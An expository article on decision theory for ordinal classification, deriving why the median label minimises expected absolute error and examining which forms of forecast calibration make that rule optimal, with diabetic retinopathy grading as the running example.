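# The median rule for ordinal labels under absolute-error loss, and the calibration it needs

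## Ordered labels, predicted probabilities and expected loss

Ordinal classification assigns a case to one of several categories that have a natural order, such as school marks, film ratings or stages of a disease. Many models for this task return a probability for each category, and a person or a rule then uses those probabilities to choose a single category. The best choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and on how well the probabilities match how often each category actually occurs.

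### A five-grade scale

Diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels of the retina, is a typical case. Thirty-one specialists from 16 countries agreed on a five-stage scale for it in *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales* (2003). According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO), one of their principles was to tie the stages to the risk that the disease will get worse. Clinicians number the stages 0 to 4: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe, and proliferative, when fragile new vessels grow and may bleed. Bragança, Caliari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* that confusing neighbouring stages may change little in a patient's care. Missing proliferative disease, however, may delay treatment and cause the patient to lose much of their sight.

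In *ORDER-DR*, Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a model that takes a photograph of the retina and returns five probabilities, one per grade. They developed it on one public collection of images and tested it on 1,744 images from another, Messidor-2. They used two rules to convert the same probabilities into a grade. The first picks the most probable grade, and the second compares the probability-weighted average grade with cut-offs fixed on the development collection. The first rule put 85.8% of the images in grade 0 and the second put 48.0% there, compared with 58% in the reference grades. Of the 110 images with severe or proliferative disease, the first rule graded about 85 too low and the second about 50 (averages over three training runs).

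### From a forecast to an expected loss

An *ordinal label* is one of K categories with a natural order, numbered 1 to K. For retinopathy K is 5, and label 1 stands for grade 0, label 2 for grade 1, and so on. A *forecast* is the set of probabilities p_1 to p_K that a model assigns to the labels for one case. They add up to 1. The *cumulative probability* F_k is the forecast probability that the label is k or lower:

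F_k = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_k

Cumulative probabilities contain the same information as the separate ones, since p_k is F_k minus F_(k−1), but they use the order of the labels. Each is the probability that the answer is yes to a question a clinician might ask, such as whether the disease is moderate at worst. F_K is always 1, so four cumulative probabilities are enough to specify a five-label forecast.

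A *loss* is a number that measures how bad it is to issue label a when the true label is y. A loss table lists the loss for every pair of labels. Under *absolute-error loss*, each entry is the number of steps between the two labels, |a − y|. Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2017) note in *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* that this loss is so common that some authors call it the ordinal regression loss.

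With a loss table and a forecast in hand, anyone can work out an *expected loss* for each label they might issue. Take the row of the table for that label, multiply each entry by the probability of the corresponding true label, and add up:

expected loss of a = p_1·L(a,1) + p_2·L(a,2) + … + p_K·L(a,K)

Here is the calculation for an invented forecast of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08.

| Issued label | True label 1 (0.40) | True label 2 (0.25) | True label 3 (0.15) | True label 4 (0.12) | True label 5 (0.08) | Expected loss |
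|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **1.03** |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.77 |

Label 2 has the lowest expected loss, although label 1 is the most probable. Label 2 is the median label, the lowest one at which the cumulative probability reaches one half, and the median label always minimizes expected loss under absolute-error loss. If the table instead assigns a loss of 1 to every mistake, however large, the expected losses are 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.92, and label 1 has the lowest. Gneiting (2017) notes in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* that two changes to a table don't affect the choice of label. Multiplying all the entries by the same positive number only changes the unit of loss. Adding a constant to every entry under one true label changes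 all the expected losses by the same amount.

With two labels, the loss table reduces to a single probability threshold. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether to biopsy a suspected cancer. If the loss from a missed cancer is nine times the loss from a needless biopsy, and correct decisions carry no loss, a biopsy minimises expected loss whenever the probability of cancer is at least 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

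One reason to judge a label by its expected loss is that, over many cases with the same true probabilities, the average loss per case settles near the expected loss, so minimising expected loss keeps the average low. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, also set out an argument from axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences. One such condition is that someone who ranks option B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, also ranks C at least as high as A. Minimising expected loss is the only criterion that fits all of the conditions. However, the argument concerns the probabilities a person holds, and these can be badly wrong even if the person satisfies every axiom.

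The *risk* of a rule is its expected loss over all the cases it is applied to. Pedregosa and colleagues write it as an average, over inputs, of the expected loss for each input. A rule that picks the label with the lowest expected loss for each case therefore also has the lowest risk overall, provided that the choice in one case does not restrict the choice in another. That condition fails for a clinic that may refer only fifty patients a week. The *Bayes rule* is the rule with the lowest possible risk given all the information in the inputs. (It is different from Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating probabilities.) The risk of the Bayes rule is rarely zero, because the input seldom determines the label.

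### Three distributions

The Bayes rule minimises expected loss under the true probabilities, and a clinician has only the model's. Even the phrase "true probabilities" is ambiguous, because a probability depends on what one takes as known. Three distributions need separate names:

- the forecast itself;
- the true distribution of labels among all the cases that receive that forecast;
- the true distribution of labels given everything in the input.

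Suppose that the model returns the forecast from the table above for a thousand images. Suppose also that half of these images show small haemorrhages near the edge of the picture, that the model takes no account of them, and that the images contain no other clue to the grade. With invented numbers, the distributions might look like this:

| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Best label under absolute error |
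|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 2 |
| True, all images with this forecast | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 3 |
| True, images with the haemorrhages | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 4 |
| True, images without them | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 2 |

The second row is the average of the two below it. Someone who trusts the forecast issues label 2. Someone who sees only the forecast, but knows from past records what tends to follow it, does best with label 3. Someone who can use the whole image issues label 4 for half the cases and label 2 for the rest. Label 3 is therefore optimal for the distribution in the second row, but not for either kind of image. Much of the argument about when to trust a model's label depends on which distribution a claim is about.

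Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, found published work that confuses a classifier's scores with the true probabilities given the input. They attribute the confusion partly to vocabulary, since "posterior probability" can mean either, and partly to incorrect plain-English definitions. Careful papers also differ in what they condition on. The "genuine" probabilities in *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) are in general conditional on the forecast, while those in Pedregosa and colleagues are conditional on the input. Below, G_k is the true probability that the label is k or lower, with the conditioning stated each time.

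The three distributions also differ in how well we can know them. We can read the forecast directly, and we can estimate the true distribution given the forecast from past cases with the same or a similar forecast. The true distribution given the whole input is usually not possible to estimate, because no two photographs are alike and each usually has only one reference grade. Datasets with several independent labels per case are an exception.

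A Bayes rule is optimal only among rules that use the same input. Sheng and colleagues gave their model a photograph but no laboratory results or treatment history, so a rule that also used the patient's blood-sugar record might well do better than the Bayes rule for photographs.

For two labels, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) prove that, as the example suggests, decisions that take the forecast at face value do no better on average than decisions based on the true frequencies behind each forecast. They also prove that decisions based on those frequencies do no better on average than decisions based on the true probabilities given the input. Correcting the forecasts can close the first gap. The second gap arises because cases with different true probabilities can receive the same forecast.

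### Calibration, with two labels and with more

Calibration relates a forecast to the true distribution among the cases that receive it. The standard example is weather forecasting, and *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) starts from it. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on for every number the forecaster uses. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported that forecasters in the United States could produce probabilities of rain that were reliable in this sense.

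Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* already raises this objection. Machine-learning models can have the same weakness in a milder form. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out that a model may ignore parts of its input and remain calibrated, as long as each forecast equals the average true probability over the cases the model fails to tell apart. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a medical example in which a calibrated model assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, though everyone in one subgroup has the disease and only 20% of another do. If the two subgroups are equally large, the average is 60% and the forecast is still calibrated.

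A model that is well calibrated on one dataset may be poorly calibrated on another. Sheng and colleagues checked their model's predicted probability that a patient has moderate disease or worse. They sorted the images into ten bins by predicted probability and compared the predictions with observed frequencies. The average gap was 0.049 on held-out images from the collection they had used for development, and 0.160 on Messidor-2. Among patients at a new hospital whom the model gives a 20% probability, the fraction who have moderate disease or worse may therefore be rather different from 20%.

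With two labels, such as rain and no rain, the forecast is one number, and the only requirement is that the frequency of rain be right among cases with the same forecast. A forecast for five labels takes four numbers, so there are several possible requirements. The frequencies could have to be right among cases that agree on all four numbers, on only one of them, or on the issued label. The requirement could also cover the whole distribution or only some feature of it. Resin and colleagues show that many such requirements are equivalent for two labels but differ for more. In one of their examples, the forecast for three labels is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the true frequencies are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. This forecast passes a check of its top probability alone, which is exactly right, even though the second label is more frequent than the first.

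The strictest requirement, agreement on all the predicted probabilities at once, is hard to check because it takes so much data. If a model rounded its probabilities to the nearest tenth, a two-label forecast could take 11 values and a five-label forecast 1,001. Messidor-2 would then have, on average, fewer than two images per possible five-label forecast. Derr and colleagues conclude that there seems to be no single "right" definition of calibration and that the choice depends on the use.

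They illustrate this with a system in Wisconsin's public schools that predicts whether a pupil will graduate on time and sorts pupils into three risk categories. Graduation rates did not match the predicted probabilities, but pupils in the "high risk" category did graduate less often than the others. The predictions may therefore have been good enough for someone who only needed to know which group to help first.

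A clinician who has five predicted probabilities but must record a single label is in a similar position. The clinician needs to know which label to choose, given how serious each possible mistake would be, and when the model's probabilities, even if imperfect, are good enough to make that choice.

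## How to pick the label, and when absolute error is the right loss

The median label minimises expected absolute error for any distribution over the labels, and the proof is short. The formulas below use F_k, but they also hold for G_k.

### Absolute error as a count of wrong answers

A scale with K labels has K − 1 *thresholds*. Threshold k lies between labels k and k + 1 and corresponds to the yes-or-no question of whether the label is k or lower. For retinopathy, the question for threshold 3 is whether the disease is no worse than moderate.

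Whoever issues a label answers all of these questions at once. Label 4 on a five-label scale means "no" to questions 1, 2 and 3 and "yes" to question 4. If the true label is 2, the right answers are "no" to question 1 and "yes" to the rest, so label 4 gets questions 2 and 3 wrong. It is also two steps from the truth. These two counts always agree, because two labels give different answers at exactly the thresholds that lie between them:

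|a − y| = the number of thresholds at which a and y give different answers

Kotłowski (2008), in *Statistical Approach to Ordinal Classification with Monotonicity Constraints*, derives absolute error in much the same way, by comparing each object with the profile of every class and adding up the errors. He sees this as a reason to treat absolute error as the canonical loss for ordered classes.

The expected loss is therefore a sum of K − 1 error probabilities. At a threshold k below the issued label a, the answer is "no", which is wrong with probability F_k. At threshold a and every threshold above it, the answer is "yes", which is wrong with probability 1 − F_k. Writing R(a) for the expected loss of label a,

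R(a) = F_1 + … + F_(a−1) + (1 − F_a) + … + (1 − F_(K−1))

### Why the median has the lowest expected loss

Moving up from label a to label a + 1 changes only one answer, the one at threshold a, from "yes" to "no". In the sum, F_a replaces 1 − F_a, and every other term stays as it was:

R(a + 1) − R(a) = F_a − (1 − F_a) = 2F_a − 1

The difference is negative when F_a is below 1/2, zero when F_a is 1/2, and positive when F_a is above 1/2. Cumulative probabilities never decrease along the scale, so once the expected loss stops falling, it can't fall again. The median label, which is the lowest label at which F_a is at least 1/2, therefore has the lowest expected loss.

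The median label also gives the more probable answer to every question. Its expected loss is the sum, over the K − 1 thresholds, of the smaller of F_k and 1 − F_k:

lowest expected loss = min(F_1, 1 − F_1) + … + min(F_(K−1), 1 − F_(K−1))

No term can exceed 1/2, so the best label on a five-label scale has an expected loss of at most two steps. A forecast reaches that limit if it puts half the probability on each end of the scale.

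*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) has the same formula for a list of separate yes-or-no labels, with a loss that counts the wrong entries. The best prediction takes the more probable answer to each question, and the lowest expected loss is the sum of the less probable answers' probabilities. Any combination of answers is allowed in that problem, but on an ordinal scale some combinations match no label, such as "yes, the disease is moderate at worst" together with "no, it is not severe at worst". The rule never produces such a combination, because F_4 is at least as large as F_3.

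*Predicting Conditional Quantiles via Reduction to Classification* (2012) sketches an argument for the median without formulas. Suppose we divide the probability into equal portions and pair each portion below the median with one above it. For any value between the two members of a pair, the distances to them add up to the same total, and for any value outside they add up to more. The median lies between the members of every pair, so no other value has a lower expected absolute error.

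### Computing the label, and what to do about ties

The procedure needs no loss table:

1. Add up the forecast probabilities, starting from label 1.
2. Stop at the first label where the running total is at least 1/2, and issue that label.

Another way is to count the thresholds at which F_k is below 1/2 and add 1. Pedregosa and colleagues define their prediction function as a similar count. The two versions give the same label whenever the F_k come from a proper forecast. They can differ when each threshold has its own separately trained model, because the outputs may then be out of order, such as 0.30, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.80. Here the running total gives label 2 and the count gives label 3. Such numbers do not describe any distribution over the labels, so it is better to put them in order before picking a label.

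Some models allow a shortcut. They compute a hidden score for each case, add random noise, and report the label of the interval that contains the result. If the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, as in the usual logistic and normal versions, the median label is the one whose interval contains the score itself. *Prédiction optimale pour un modèle ordinal à covariables fonctionnelles* (2025) presents this rule alongside the most probable class and calls it "LAD" prediction, for "least absolute difference". With skewed noise, the shortcut can give the wrong label, so adding up the probabilities is safer.

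A tie occurs when some F_k is exactly 1/2. With the forecast 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, F_2 is 1/2, and labels 2 and 3 both have an expected loss of 0.9. Label 2 is the *lower median*, the lowest label at which F_k is at least 1/2. Label 3 is the *upper median*, the lowest label at which F_k is more than 1/2. Any labels between the lower and upper medians have zero probability and the same expected loss as the medians. With the forecast 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, for example, all five labels have an expected loss of 2.

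Kotłowski breaks ties by taking the lowest label, so that the rule gives a single answer, and the definition of the median label used here does the same. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) says that any median works. A clinic that would rather grade too high than too low could therefore take the upper median in a tie without raising its expected absolute error. But if it thinks grading too low is worse in general, it should change the loss, because that preference also matters in many cases without ties.

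### A forecast with two peaks

The difference between the median and other ways of picking the label is easiest to see when a forecast has two peaks. *What label should we assign?* (2025), a short article by the mathematician Rosario Delgado in Divulga UAB, uses such a forecast for a satisfaction scale, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25 for the five answers from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied".

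| Label | Probability | F_k | Change in expected loss if one moves up a label | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very dissatisfied | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.30 | 2.05 |
| 2, dissatisfied | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 1.75 |
| 3, neutral | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 1.55 |
| 4, satisfied | 0.30 | 0.75 | +0.50 | **1.45** |
| 5, very satisfied | 0.25 | 1.00 | | 1.95 |

The most probable label, or *mode*, is 1, which has the highest expected loss. The probability-weighted average, or *mean*, is 3.05, which rounds to 3. Label 3 has close to the lowest expected loss, although its probability is only 5%. The running total first reaches one half at label 4, so the median label is "satisfied". As a check, the smaller of F_k and 1 − F_k at the four thresholds is 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.25, and these add up to 1.45, the expected loss of label 4.

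Forecasts like this one are unusual. Yamasaki (2026), in *Unimodality-Promoting Regularized Learning for Ordinal Regression*, estimated the distribution of labels given the input in 21 datasets and counted how often it had a single peak. In the datasets with five categories, at least 89% of the distributions had a single peak, compared with 13% of distributions drawn at random. In those with ten categories, the share ranged from 23% to almost 100%, and the distributions with more than one peak were usually close to having only one.

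The mode and the median can differ even when the forecast has a single peak. The forecast 0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.19 never rises from left to right, so its mode is label 1, but its median is label 3. The expected loss is 1.96 for label 1 and 1.20 for label 3. The mode and the median must agree if one label has a probability above 1/2, because the labels below it then add up to less than 1/2 and the running total first reaches 1/2 at that label.

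### Earlier statements of the rule

Delgado (2025) presents the median rule as new in *Ord-MAP criterion*, but the rule is much older. "MAP" stands for "maximum a posteriori", the usual name for choosing the most probable label. Delgado proves that the median rule minimises expected absolute error and compares it with the mode on real and simulated data.

In a 1774 memoir, Pierre-Simon Laplace considered how to choose a single time for an event that several observers had recorded differently. He showed that the median, the instant that the true time is equally likely to precede or follow, is also the instant with the smallest expected error. According to Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, the memoir is arguably the most influential article in mathematical statistics from before 1800. The modern proof for continuous quantities, as in StatProofBook's *The median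 minimizes the mean absolute error*, sets the derivative of the expected loss to zero. The derivative at a is the probability of a value below a minus the probability of one above it, and 2F_a − 1 plays the same role for discrete labels.

Researchers had also applied the rule to ordered labels long before 2025. Marlin (2003), in *Modeling User Rating Profiles For Collaborative Filtering*, built a model that gives a probability for each rating a user might give a film. Marlin notes that the most probable, expected and median ratings each minimise a different kind of prediction error, and predicts the median because it minimises mean absolute error. Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Słowiński, in *Ordinal Classification with Decision Rules*, list the mode, the median and the mean as the best predictions under three different losses. Kotłowski's 2008 dissertation takes the result from decision theory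 textbooks. Both *Predicting Conditional Quantiles via Reduction to Classification* and *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* call the result well known.

Delgado also describes the rule using the *ranked probability score*, which measures how far a forecast was from the label that occurred. The score is the sum over k of the squared difference between F_k and an indicator that is 1 if the true label is k or lower and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. Delgado defines the Ord-MAP label as the label that, if true, would give the forecast its best score, and proves that this label also minimises expected absolute error. The same result follows from the threshold sums. Moving the supposed true label from a to a + 1 changes the score by F_a² − (1 − F_a)², which equals 2F_a − 1. Expected absolute error changes by the same amount, so the two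 quantities differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the label.

### Does the rule need distances between the categories?

One objection to absolute error is that ordinal scales have no distances. Absolute error counts the step from mild to moderate retinopathy and the step from severe to proliferative as 1 each, which seems to assume that they are equally large, but nobody has measured whether they are. Delgado herself describes the distances between ordered classes as undefined, and Kotłowski calls them usually meaningless.

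For the choice of label, the objection has a good answer. Give the categories any numbers s(1) to s(K), as long as each is larger than the one before, and let the loss be the difference between the numbers of the issued and the true label. The gap at threshold k then has some positive width w_k = s(k+1) − s(k), and a wrong answer at that threshold costs w_k instead of 1. Moving up a label now changes the expected loss by

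w_a · (2F_a − 1)

Because w_a is positive, the change has the same sign as before, and the expected loss is still lowest at the median label. Kotłowski proves this and calls the median "a purely ordinal operation".

In the satisfaction forecast, for example, changing the category numbers to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 changes the expected losses to 3.30, 3.00, 2.80, 2.70 and 5.70. Label 4 still has the lowest expected loss, although that loss rises from 1.45 to 2.70. The mean rises from 3.05 to 4.30, so choosing the category number nearest the mean now gives label 4 instead of 3, even though there is no new information about the customer.

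The average loss of a rule does depend on the spacing, however, and so can the comparison of two models. Suppose that model A confuses labels 1 and 2 in 20 of 100 cases, that model B confuses labels 4 and 5 in 10 of the same cases, and that neither makes other mistakes. With the numbers 1 to 5, the average losses are 0.20 for A and 0.10 for B. With 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, they are 0.20 and 0.60, so A now has the lower loss. Anyone who reports a mean absolute error has therefore chosen a spacing, even if the labels issued did not depend on it. Delgado mentions measures that avoid this, such as Kendall's tau-b, which depend only on whether pairs of cases are in the right order, but these don't measure how large the errors are.

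Kotłowski argues that ranking the cases instead of labelling them doesn't avoid the need for distances. A ranking has to be cut into classes before anyone can issue a label, and, on this argument, choosing where to cut means minimising some loss on the labels, whether explicitly or implicitly.

The other limit concerns what kind of loss a change of numbers can represent. Two conditions have to hold:

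- The costs add up along the scale, so that confusing labels 1 and 3 costs as much as confusing 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 together.
- At each threshold, erring upwards costs as much as erring downwards.

Absolute error can't represent a loss that breaks either condition, whatever numbers the labels are given. In retinopathy the second condition is doubtful, because missing proliferative disease may do far more harm than a false alarm. Widening the gap between severe and proliferative disease doesn't help, because it raises the penalty for both errors equally. The median rule doesn't need distances between labels, but someone who knows the consequences has to judge how errors in the two directions compare.

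### Other losses and the labels they favour

*From Ordinal Ranking to Binary Classification* (Lin, 2010) presents zero-one, absolute and squared loss as lists of costs. The first three rows of the table below follow that list for a true label of 2, and the other two rows add losses that penalize predictions differently depending on whether they are too high or too low. The last column gives the best label for the satisfaction forecast under each loss.

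| Loss | Cost of issuing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 if the true label is 2 | Best label | Satisfaction forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | mode | 1 |
| Absolute | 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | median | 4 |
| Squared | 1, 0, 1, 4, 9 | rounded mean | 3 |
| Too low costs double | 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 | lowest label with F_k at least 2/3 | 4 |
| Too high costs double | 1, 0, 2, 4, 6 | lowest label with F_k at least 1/3 | 1 |

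Dembczyński and colleagues conclude from results of this kind that any model that estimates the probabilities can be used for all of these losses. Only the last step, choosing a label from the probabilities, has to change.

Under **zero-one loss**, the expected loss of label a is 1 − p_a, so the most probable label is best. This suits a task in which all wrong labels are equally useless, such as sorting parts into bins when a part in the wrong bin doesn't fit. For most ordinal scales, it has the odd consequence that moving probability to a higher label can lower the best label. Kotłowski shows this with three labels. Suppose that the probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for one patient, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for a second, sicker patient. The only difference is that some probability has moved from label 1 to label 2, yet the mode drops from 3 to 2. The median is 2 for both. Kotłowski proves that,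 among losses equal to the number of steps between the predicted and true labels raised to a fixed power, this kind of reversal is impossible if and only if the power is at least 1. Absolute error has a power of 1, the lowest that meets this requirement.

**Squared loss.** The expected squared loss of label a is the variance of the distribution plus the squared distance from a to the mean. The best whole-number label is therefore the one nearest to the mean, which is 3 for the satisfaction forecast. One three-step error adds as much loss as nine one-step errors, so the rule may choose a very unlikely label to avoid large errors. Squared loss makes sense if the numbers measure something, as with age bands of equal width, and large errors are disproportionately harmful. If the numbers are arbitrary, a different spacing can change the label, as shown above.

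**Unequal penalties for grading too high and too low.** Suppose that each step too low adds u to the loss and each step too high adds o. Moving up from label a to a + 1 then raises the expected loss by o·F_a and lowers it by u·(1 − F_a). The best label is therefore the lowest a for which F_a is at least u/(u + o). This label is a *quantile*, and it is the median when u = o. Kotłowski gives a medical reason for using a different quantile, since it is probably more dangerous to regard patients as healthier than they are than to regard them as sicker. If grading too low is four times as bad as grading too high, the cut-off is 4/5, and the best label for the satisfaction forecast is 5.

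The biopsy example applies the same rule to two labels. Its 10% threshold for the probability of cancer corresponds to a 90% threshold for the probability of no cancer.

The label can be sensitive to the relative weights of upward and downward errors when a forecast is spread out. In the table, weighting upward errors twice as heavily as downward errors moves the satisfaction forecast from label 4 to label 1. The spacing of the labels still makes no difference, because Kotłowski's theorem covers any fixed ratio of u to o.

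If the ratio varies from one threshold to another, each question has its own cut-off, and the best answers may contradict each other. With a cut-off of 0.30 at threshold 1 and 0.50 elsewhere, the satisfaction forecast gives "yes" at threshold 1, "no" at thresholds 2 and 3, and "yes" at threshold 4. No label matches all four answers. In that case one has to use the loss table to compute the expected loss of every label, which is quick for five labels.

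**Class-balanced absolute error.** When most cases have the same label, a rule can achieve a low average loss while doing badly on all the others. Some evaluations therefore compute the mean absolute error separately for each true label and then average the K results. If π_y is the share of cases whose true label is y, each such case has a weight proportional to 1/π_y, and the expected loss of label a is proportional to the sum over y of (p_y/π_y)·|a − y|. This is absolute error with different probabilities, so the best label is the median after dividing each p_y by π_y and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

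Suppose a forecast gives labels 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, so the median label is 2. If the labels make up 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of all cases, dividing each probability by its label's share and rescaling gives roughly 0.14, 0.21, 0.17, 0.21 and 0.27, and the median becomes 3. Choosing 3 improves the balanced score but raises the expected error for this patient from 1.03 to 1.33 steps. The balanced score should therefore be used only by people who want each label to carry equal weight, not just a more even-looking evaluation. Label shares also differ between hospitals, so the same forecast can lead to different labels at different hospitals.

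### Quadratic weighted kappa

All of the losses so far assign a cost to each case and average the costs. *Quadratic weighted kappa*, a common score for grading tasks, does not. It compares the average squared error with the average one would get by pairing the issued labels with the true labels at random:

kappa = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error under random pairing)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random pairing. Kappa's denominator depends on all the labels issued, so changing the label of one case changes how much every other error counts. If a rule issues the same label for all cases, random pairing changes nothing, so kappa is 0 whichever label it is.

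It is still possible to describe the best rule for a large dataset. Write m for the mean of a case's forecast, M for the mean of the true labels over the whole dataset, and κ for the highest kappa that any rule can reach with these forecasts. If the forecasts are correct, the best label for the case is the one nearest to

M + (m − M)/κ

The reason is that a rule reaches the score κ only if it minimises the average squared error minus (1 − κ) times the random-pairing average. With κ fixed, this difference is a sum over separate cases, and the expression above gives the minimum for each. The rule stretches each case's mean away from the overall average, and stretches it more on harder datasets because κ is lower.

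The difficulty is that κ depends on all the forecasts together. Suppose the overall average is 2 and one patient's forecast has a mean of 2.45. If the best possible κ is 0.95, the expression gives about 2.47, and the patient should get label 2. If it is 0.60, the expression gives 2.75, and the patient should get label 3. The same patient with the same forecast gets a different label because the other patients differ. That may be acceptable in a competition, but it is hard to defend for grading a person's disease.

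### Median labels are less varied than true labels

The median rule picks a label for each case separately, and the overall distribution of its labels can differ greatly from that of the true labels. Suppose there are three labels and six equally frequent forecasts, one for each ordering of the probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Suppose also that the forecasts are *auto-calibrated*, which means that among all cases given the same full forecast, the labels occur with the forecast probabilities. The three true labels are then equally common, because each has an average probability of one third.

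The median label is 2 for every forecast, because label 1 or label 3 would need a probability of at least 0.50 and the largest probability in any forecast is 0.45. The forecasts contain useful information about who is likely to be at the bottom or top of the scale, but the issued labels contain none of it. The probabilities are sound, and no other rule based on them has a lower expected absolute error.

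On longer scales too, an end label needs at least half of the probability to be the median, whereas a middle label can be the median with very little. But the more uncertain a model is, the more its labels tend to gather around the median of the whole population, which isn't always in the middle of the scale. A model with no information about individual patients, which predicts the overall frequencies for everyone, gives everyone the population median. In Messidor-2, that would be grade 0, because 58% of the images have that grade.

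Choosing the most probable label has a similar effect on categories without an order. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) studied a commercial file of American voters that includes a model's estimates of each person's race or ethnicity. In North Carolina, where voters can report their own, assigning each voter the most probable label gave 28.2% fewer African-American voters than self-reports did. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this shortfall, and turning probabilities into single labels accounted for the other 11.9. Dong and colleagues also prove that better probabilities cannot entirely remove the part caused by single labels unless the model identifies everyone's label with certainty.

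This matters to anyone who counts the grades, though not to a doctor who needs one grade for one patient and accepts absolute error as the loss. A health service that uses median labels to estimate how many patients have proliferative disease will probably get too low a figure if the disease is rare and the model's predictions are often uncertain. Comparisons over time can also mislead, because if a hospital switches to a model with more certain predictions, the number of patients given the top grade may rise even though the patients are no sicker.

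Adding up the probabilities instead of counting the chosen labels corrects the counts. In the example with six forecasts, this gives exactly one third for each label. Dong and colleagues likewise recommend using the probabilities wherever the task allows it. A decision that depends on a single threshold, such as whether to refer everyone with moderate disease or worse, requires only the relevant F_k and the losses for the two errors, not the full label.

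Sometimes people need individual labels whose totals are also right, which raises the expected absolute error. In the example, drawing each label at random with the forecast probabilities reproduces the equal shares on average but raises the expected error from 0.67 to 0.85. Dong and colleagues instead choose all the labels together, keeping as much accuracy as possible while matching the desired totals. In the example, the lowest expected absolute error that can be reached this way is 0.73, by giving each case its most probable label. That label is right in 45% of cases, whereas the median label is right in only a third.

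## Which kind of calibration makes the median label optimal

The median of the true distribution is always a best label under absolute error, but a clinician can only compute the median of the forecast. How accurate the forecast has to be depends on which other rules the median label should match or beat. These might be all rules that use the photograph, all rules that use only the forecast, or only rules that take the issued label and sometimes replace it with another. Each comparison has a sufficient condition on the forecast. Several other well-known kinds of calibration are not sufficient, even though they sound equally suitable.

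### Correct probabilities for every input

The strictest condition requires F_k = G_k for every case and every k, where G_k is conditional on the whole input. The forecast's median label is then also the median label of the true distribution for that input, so choosing it is the Bayes rule.

This condition is mainly a benchmark, because it is usually impossible to check. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) explains, for two labels, that even a large average error doesn't show that a model violates the condition. The error may arise because the outcomes are inherently random, or because the model is too simple to find a pattern that exists.

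### Auto-calibration

An auto-calibrated forecast only has to be right on average over the cases that receive it, so F_k again equals G_k, but G_k is now conditional on the forecast. Probabilities that are correct for every input meet this condition, because cases with the same forecast then have the same true distribution.

The converse is false. The invented model ignores small haemorrhages and gives a thousand images the same forecast. If we replace that forecast with the true frequencies among those images (0.25, 0.20, 0.25, 0.18 and 0.12), and no other images receive the new forecast, it meets the condition. But it is still wrong both for the images with haemorrhages and for those without.

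Auto-calibration makes the median label the best one among all rules that see only the forecast. Consider all cases with the same forecast, and suppose a rule gives them label a. Under auto-calibration, the true labels in these cases occur with the forecast probabilities, so the rule's average loss is the expected loss of a under the forecast. The median label minimises this expected loss. Drawing the label at random can't lower the loss further, because the result is a weighted average of the expected losses of the labels in the draw. Since the median label minimises the average loss for each forecast, it also minimises the average loss over all cases.

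For the thousand images, the original forecast leads to label 2 and an average error of 1.22 steps. The corrected forecast leads to label 3 and an average error of 1.12, the lowest that a rule can reach without further information from the image. A rule that uses the haemorrhages reaches 0.85.

A second proof uses Gopalan and Hu's description of calibration, which compares the real world with an imagined one. The imagined world has the same inputs and forecasts, but each label is drawn at random from its forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, pairs of forecast and label have the same distribution in both worlds, so any rule that uses only the forecast has the same average loss in both. In the imagined world the forecasts are correct for every input, so the median label is the Bayes rule. Therefore, in the real world, no rule based on the forecast alone has a lower average loss than the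 median label.

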